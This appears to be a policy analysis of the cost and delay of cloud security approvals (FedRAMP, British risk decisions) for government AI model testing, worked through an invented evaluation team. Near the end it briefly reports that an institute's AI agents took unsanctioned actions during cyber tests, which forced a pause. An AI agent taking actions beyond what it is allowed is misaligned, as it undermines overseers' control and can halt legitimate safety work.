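A cloud provider that wants government customers in several countries must get approval under each country's scheme separately, and each approval costs money. The best American cost figures come from *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They cover FedRAMP authorizations from 2020 to 2022, before the current reforms, and none is specific to AI testing.

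### What providers and agencies told the auditors

GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 cloud providers. Eight providers gave costs, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and added up to about $12.4 million, an average of $1.55 million each. Three providers had no data and two didn't reply.

Much of the range comes from companies counting different things. All eight included the fee for an independent assessor, but four left out their own staff and contractors. One company's figure of about $367,000 was the assessor's fee alone, so a budget based on it would omit most of the work. A small company reported $3 million, which also covered staff, contractors and infrastructure upgrades.

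Agencies have costs too, because the first agency to authorize a service, called its sponsor, has to review the whole package. Five agencies estimated what they had spent on 59 sponsorships.

| Agency | Sponsorships with a cost | Estimated cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | About $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | About $69,000 on average |
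| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average |
| Homeland Security | 7 | About $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Treasury | 5 | About $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | About $18,000 on average |

The sixth agency, the Department of Labor, didn't track its costs. Most of the others used estimates of staff time and pay, and a single average from Veterans Affairs covers 27 of the 59 sponsorships. Treasury and Homeland Security also included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the cloud service. Their figures are the closest to what the invented testing team would spend, since it needs an ATO for its own system, but GAO doesn't separate that cost from the rest.

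OMB had not told agencies which costs to record. GAO concluded that OMB would therefore not know whether FedRAMP was reducing costs, which was one of the reasons for creating it. FedRAMP consulted on reporting assessment costs in January 2026 and published the outcome in February, so better figures may follow.

### How long FedRAMP takes

GSA (2025) announced in August that it had cut the time for authorizations from over a year to about five weeks. The five weeks cover only FedRAMP's own review, which is the last step; two weeks earlier, FedRAMP (2025) had called this a "typical review time". Before that review starts, a provider on the usual route finds a sponsor, writes its documents, pays for an assessment and waits for the sponsor's decision.

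In its review of the fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) says that a newcomer in late 2024 could expect to spend two to three years on the whole process, if it found a sponsor at all. The review also quotes a 2023 complaint by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, about waits for approval of changes to services already in use. In Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026), FedRAMP's director says that the final review still averages under 30 days. For the independent assessment, Lazarus Alliance's *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* gives a median from 12 assessments, though the firm sells this service.

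| Date | What the figure measures | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Approval of a significant change | 4 to 12 months | Business Software Alliance |
| Late 2024 | The whole process for a newcomer | 2 to 3 years | FedRAMP |
| Late 2024 | FedRAMP's final review | Over a year, at times nearly two | FedRAMP |
| July 2025 | FedRAMP's review | Under five weeks | FedRAMP |
| February 2026 | FedRAMP's final review | Under 30 days | Federal News Network |
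| 2026 | Independent assessment, from first meeting to draft report | 42 working days (median) | Lazarus Alliance |

The improvement is large but applies to only one step. Suppose a provider in 2024 needed 30 months, including 18 for the final review. If that review had taken one month, the whole process would still have taken 13.

The faster review also depends on staffing. FedRAMP's director says that fewer than 20 of its more than 80 staff worked on assessments before FedRAMP moved nearly everyone onto the backlog. By November 2026, nearly 100 products had started certification under 20x, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. If many of them submit at once, the backlog could return.

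The time taken for a full Class C certification under 20x can be worked out for only one case so far. FedRAMP (2026) set 31 August as the opening date for applications and announced the first certification, for the AI search company Perplexity, on 2 November. The formal process therefore took at most nine weeks, not counting preparation. During the pilots, GSA had promised to cut the time "from months to a few weeks".

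A quick certificate also helps less if agencies don't know how to use it. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reported in May that most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package. The first three companies in the Moderate pilot each got five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting, and FedRAMP could hardly offer that much time to 100 applicants.

### What a British department pays for

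At OFFICIAL, Britain has no certificate to put a price on. A department's spending on an approval is spread across salaries, contracts and the cloud bill, and a total comparable with GAO's would have to include at least:

- the time that the risk owner, security advisers and architects spend on the decision
- checks of the provider's evidence against the NCSC's cloud principles
- penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and the repairs that follow
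- monitoring and stored logs for as long as the host runs
- for SECRET work, a separate network, formal accreditation and vetted staff

AISI wrote in 2024 that it regularly ran penetration tests on its development environment, hardened its staff's devices and could call on qualified security professionals, but it gave no prices. Its later two-week attack on a copy of its own platform used less than £1,000 of model time. If six people had worked on it full-time at £1,000 a day each (both assumed), their time would have cost £60,000, more than sixty times as much as the model time.

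### The invented test in three cases

The invented team has access to the model for three weeks, or 15 working days. In all three cases below, every number of days and every cost is assumed unless the text names a source. Three people work on each approval, at a cost of 1,000 a day each in dollars or pounds. Any building that must finish before the test can start counts towards the approval days, so the share of the window lost is:

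share lost = approval days ÷ window days

In the first case, the team already has an approved host. The American team uses a High-certified cloud and has an ATO that covers tests of this kind. Its security officer checks that the new model, data and tools fall within the ATO, and staff open the accounts and connect to the developer. The British team does the same under its risk owner's existing approval. It may also need permission from whoever wrote the -SENSITIVE questions to send them to the developer. Either team might spend 6,000 and take two days, or 13% of its 15-day window.

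In the second case, the team has a host, but the developer offers the weights instead of remote access. The team needs to add processors to run the model and a better-protected store for the weights, which is a significant change to the system. In the third case, the team has no host and builds one on a certified American cloud, or on a commercial cloud that the British department trusts.

| Working days, all assumed | Changed host, US | Changed host, UK | New host, US | New host, UK |
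|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the ratings, roles and controls | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Build | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Write up the evidence | 2 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Test | 5 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Fix flaws | 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Get a decision | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total days** | **20** | **14** | **110** | **85** |
| Total as a share of 15 days | 133% | 93% | 733% | 567% |
| Staff, at 3,000 a day | $60,000 | £42,000 | $330,000 | £255,000 |
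| Outside testers | $20,000 | £20,000 | $80,000 | £80,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$80,000** | **£62,000** | **$410,000** | **£335,000** |

The British totals are lower because a risk owner can decide how much evidence is enough, while an American assessor works through a baseline. This difference comes from the rules, and nobody has measured it for AI tests. The $410,000 for a new American host is within the range of Treasury's estimates, so it is not implausible.

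Changing the host makes the American team miss the whole window and leaves the British team one day with the model. Building and repairs take eight days in both countries, so neither government could save that time by reforming its security rules. Without those eight days, the American team would still lose 80% of its window and the British team 40%. Either team should accept remote access for this test and prepare the host change for the next one.

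The delay is longer if the American cloud provider also has to make a transformative change to its certified service, which requires 30 business days' notice. Even then, it is much shorter than the 4 to 12 months that the trade group complained about.

If they need a new host, both teams miss this model entirely. The American team would wait even longer if the cloud it wanted had no certification. The published steps on the Rev5 route take about 63 working days, based on Lazarus Alliance's figure of 42 for the assessment and about 21 for the final review. That is more than four of the team's windows, not counting preparation, repairs or the agency's own decision.

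Rev5 also closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027. According to FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027*, a complete package must be in active review by then, usually with an agency ATO already signed. A provider that starts in December 2026 has about 27 weeks to reach that point. If the assessment takes the median time, the provider and its sponsor have about 19 weeks for everything else. The newer route is not yet open for the team's High-rated biology data.

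### More tests or a cheaper approval

The three cases suggest that a team should build its host before it needs one and use it often. The cost of each evaluation is:

cost per evaluation = (approval cost + upkeep) ÷ number of evaluations + running cost

Suppose the new American host has a useful life of three years, upkeep is $100,000 a year, and each evaluation costs $40,000 to run. The approval cost is the $410,000 from the table, which includes building the host.

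| Evaluations in three years | Cost of each | Cost of each if the approval were half the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750,000 | $545,000 |
| 5 | $182,000 | $141,000 |
| 10 | $111,000 | $90,500 |
| 20 | $75,500 | $65,250 |

A team that runs ten evaluations would save $20,500 on each if the approval cost half as much, and $35,500 on each if it ran twenty evaluations at the full price. Doubling the number of evaluations would save more even if the invented numbers were different, because it halves each one's share of both the approval and the upkeep, whereas a half-price approval leaves the upkeep as it was. The advantage shrinks if upkeep rises with use, for example because someone has to review the logs of every test.

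Reusing a host also reduces the average delay. A team that starts building when the first model arrives loses the whole testing window for that model. If it then reuses the host and loses two days on each of the next nine tests, it loses an average of 22% of the window across all ten. A team that built a new host for every test would lose all ten windows.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so a government institute can plausibly spread its costs this way. A small evaluator with a single government contract might run one test and bear the full $750,000, so it would have good reason to ask the agency for space on an existing host.

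Organizations can also share the cost of checking a cloud. By April 2023, the 24 largest American agencies had used FedRAMP authorizations 1,478 times across 300 services, an average of nearly five uses per service. Only 256 of those uses, about 17%, were at the High level required for the biology questions. FedRAMP counted another 350 reuses in fiscal 2025, but it stopped showing reuse figures on its public marketplace in July 2026.

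Whether central checking saves work depends on how many organizations want the service. Suppose a central check takes 60 staff days, plus two for each organization that relies on it, and that a department working alone needs ten (all assumed). For *n* organizations, the two approaches take equal effort when:

60 + 2*n* = 10*n*, so *n* = 7.5

By these numbers, the American approach takes less work once a service has eight customers, and the British one takes less for a service that only a few departments want. The average American service had fewer than eight users, but that average mixes specialist products with the big general-purpose clouds. A cloud large enough to host AI tests probably has far more than eight government customers, while an unusual service from a small AI company may never get that many.

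### Short windows and frequent releases

Three weeks is long by recent standards. Besides the short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only one week with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The two days of approval in the first case would take up 40% of the one-week window but 10% of the EU's.

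A team that lost two days of a five-day window to paperwork would have just enough time to run the quickest kind of test. AISI's lightest, fully automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, the team could report it but would have no time left to investigate further, because the next tier of tests takes another one to two weeks and the most thorough tests can take several weeks.

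AISI deals with short windows by doing as much as possible before it connects to the model, including designing and reviewing its experiments and even approving draft reports. A security officer can prepare the host meanwhile. AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier version similar enough to the one the developer will release. That would give everyone more time, including whoever signs the approval, but the results might not apply to the final model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly even in the last 20 business days before release.

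Building and approving a new host can take about as long as the wait for the next model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 about 18 weeks later, in September. The invented American host takes 22 weeks to build and approve, and the British one takes 17. If both teams had started when Sonnet 4 was released, the British host would have been ready about a week before Sonnet 4.5 and the American host about four weeks after it, though the invented numbers are too rough to establish which is faster. Under the old FedRAMP process, which took two to three years, developers could have released several generations of models before a provider was approved.

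### Costs outside the approval budget

Certified services have often lagged behind commercial ones. According to FedRAMP's review of fiscal 2025, nearly every service it authorized in the previous two years was a government-focused version. The lag may affect the second AI model, which grades the answers, but it doesn't affect the new model under test, which comes straight from its developer.

Suppose the tested model answers 120 of the 200 biology questions correctly, and an older grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. The score falls from 60% to 54%, and the team understates the danger. Human experts could check all 200 replies instead of a sample of 40. At 15 minutes each, that would take 50 hours instead of ten. (The error rate, sample size and checking time are all assumed.)

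A team that tests models from their weights may have to reserve processors on an approved host so that they are available when a developer delivers a model. Reserving eight at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000 a year. Four three-week tests would use about $48,000 of that, even if they ran day and night, and the remaining $162,000 would pay for keeping the processors available between tests. The team could instead rent by the hour, but its approved cloud might not have spare processors when a model arrives.

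An approved host may also block software that researchers routinely install. If a test turns out to need four new packages, and each takes an assumed half day to check, the loss in the first case doubles to four days, or 27% of the window. Preparing tests in advance also helps here, because researchers find out early which packages they need.

A specialist waiting to be vetted still draws a salary. If classified work would have filled a quarter of her time, an eight-month wait at $1,000 a day wastes about $42,500, assuming she can do useful work in the remaining time. The bigger loss is usually that nobody else on the team can do the classified work.

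Developers spend time on security as well. Charnock and colleagues point out that the staff needed to set up safeguards for outside testing may lack the time or experience to do it. They suggest naming one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't renegotiate everything each time.

### Does approval slow testing or make it possible?

The durations above are for cloud services in general, and the longest predate the 2025 reforms. Approvals that long could delay AI testing, but the figures don't show how often an ATO or a British risk decision has delayed or prevented an AI evaluation.

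Strict rules may also fail to provide the security they are meant to provide. Nine agencies told OMB they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization in early fiscal 2023. Two of the agencies GAO questioned said they had specific needs or had been using some services since before FedRAMP existed. According to GAO, neither blamed delay. Still, a researcher facing a 22-week wait might be tempted to use an unapproved account.

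But some material, such as classified answers, is available only to teams with an approved host. Developers can set similar conditions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could share high-risk internal reports, such as those on biology, only with evaluators that have strong security. They also argue that technical and legal safeguards could allow deeper access to models. According to research they cite, access to a model's internal workings can reveal dangerous abilities that prompting alone misses.

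In the invented test, a team might reasonably give up two of its 15 days for permission to train the model further on biology data, because it would then learn more in the other 13 about what a determined attacker could achieve. But Charnock and colleagues don't show that any developer has granted deeper access because an evaluator had an approved host. FedRAMP makes a comparable claim for ordinary government work. In a post quoted by FedScoop, it wrote that 20x gives agencies "previously impossible-to-use capabilities", but it also admitted that it lacks the data to show how widely they use the certified products.

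The evidence that weak controls can stop testing is firmer, though it comes from one case. AISI discovered its agents' unsanctioned actions on 28 July 2026, paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and reported on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work. The two dates are about 46 working days apart, or three of the invented team's windows.

As a rough test, an extra check is worth the time if it prevents more delay than it adds, on average. A two-day check before every cyber test saves time overall if it lowers the chance of a 46-day stoppage by more than 2 ÷ 46, or about 4 percentage points per test. If a stoppage would hold up three tests at once, a reduction of about 1.5 points is enough. This calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, which would justify more caution.

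It also assumes that the check can catch the problem, and in AISI's case a standard approval might not have. Two days spent checking what the agent can reach would be more likely to catch it than two days on the password policy. If the security officer does this check before the developer sends the credentials, the team loses none of its testing window.
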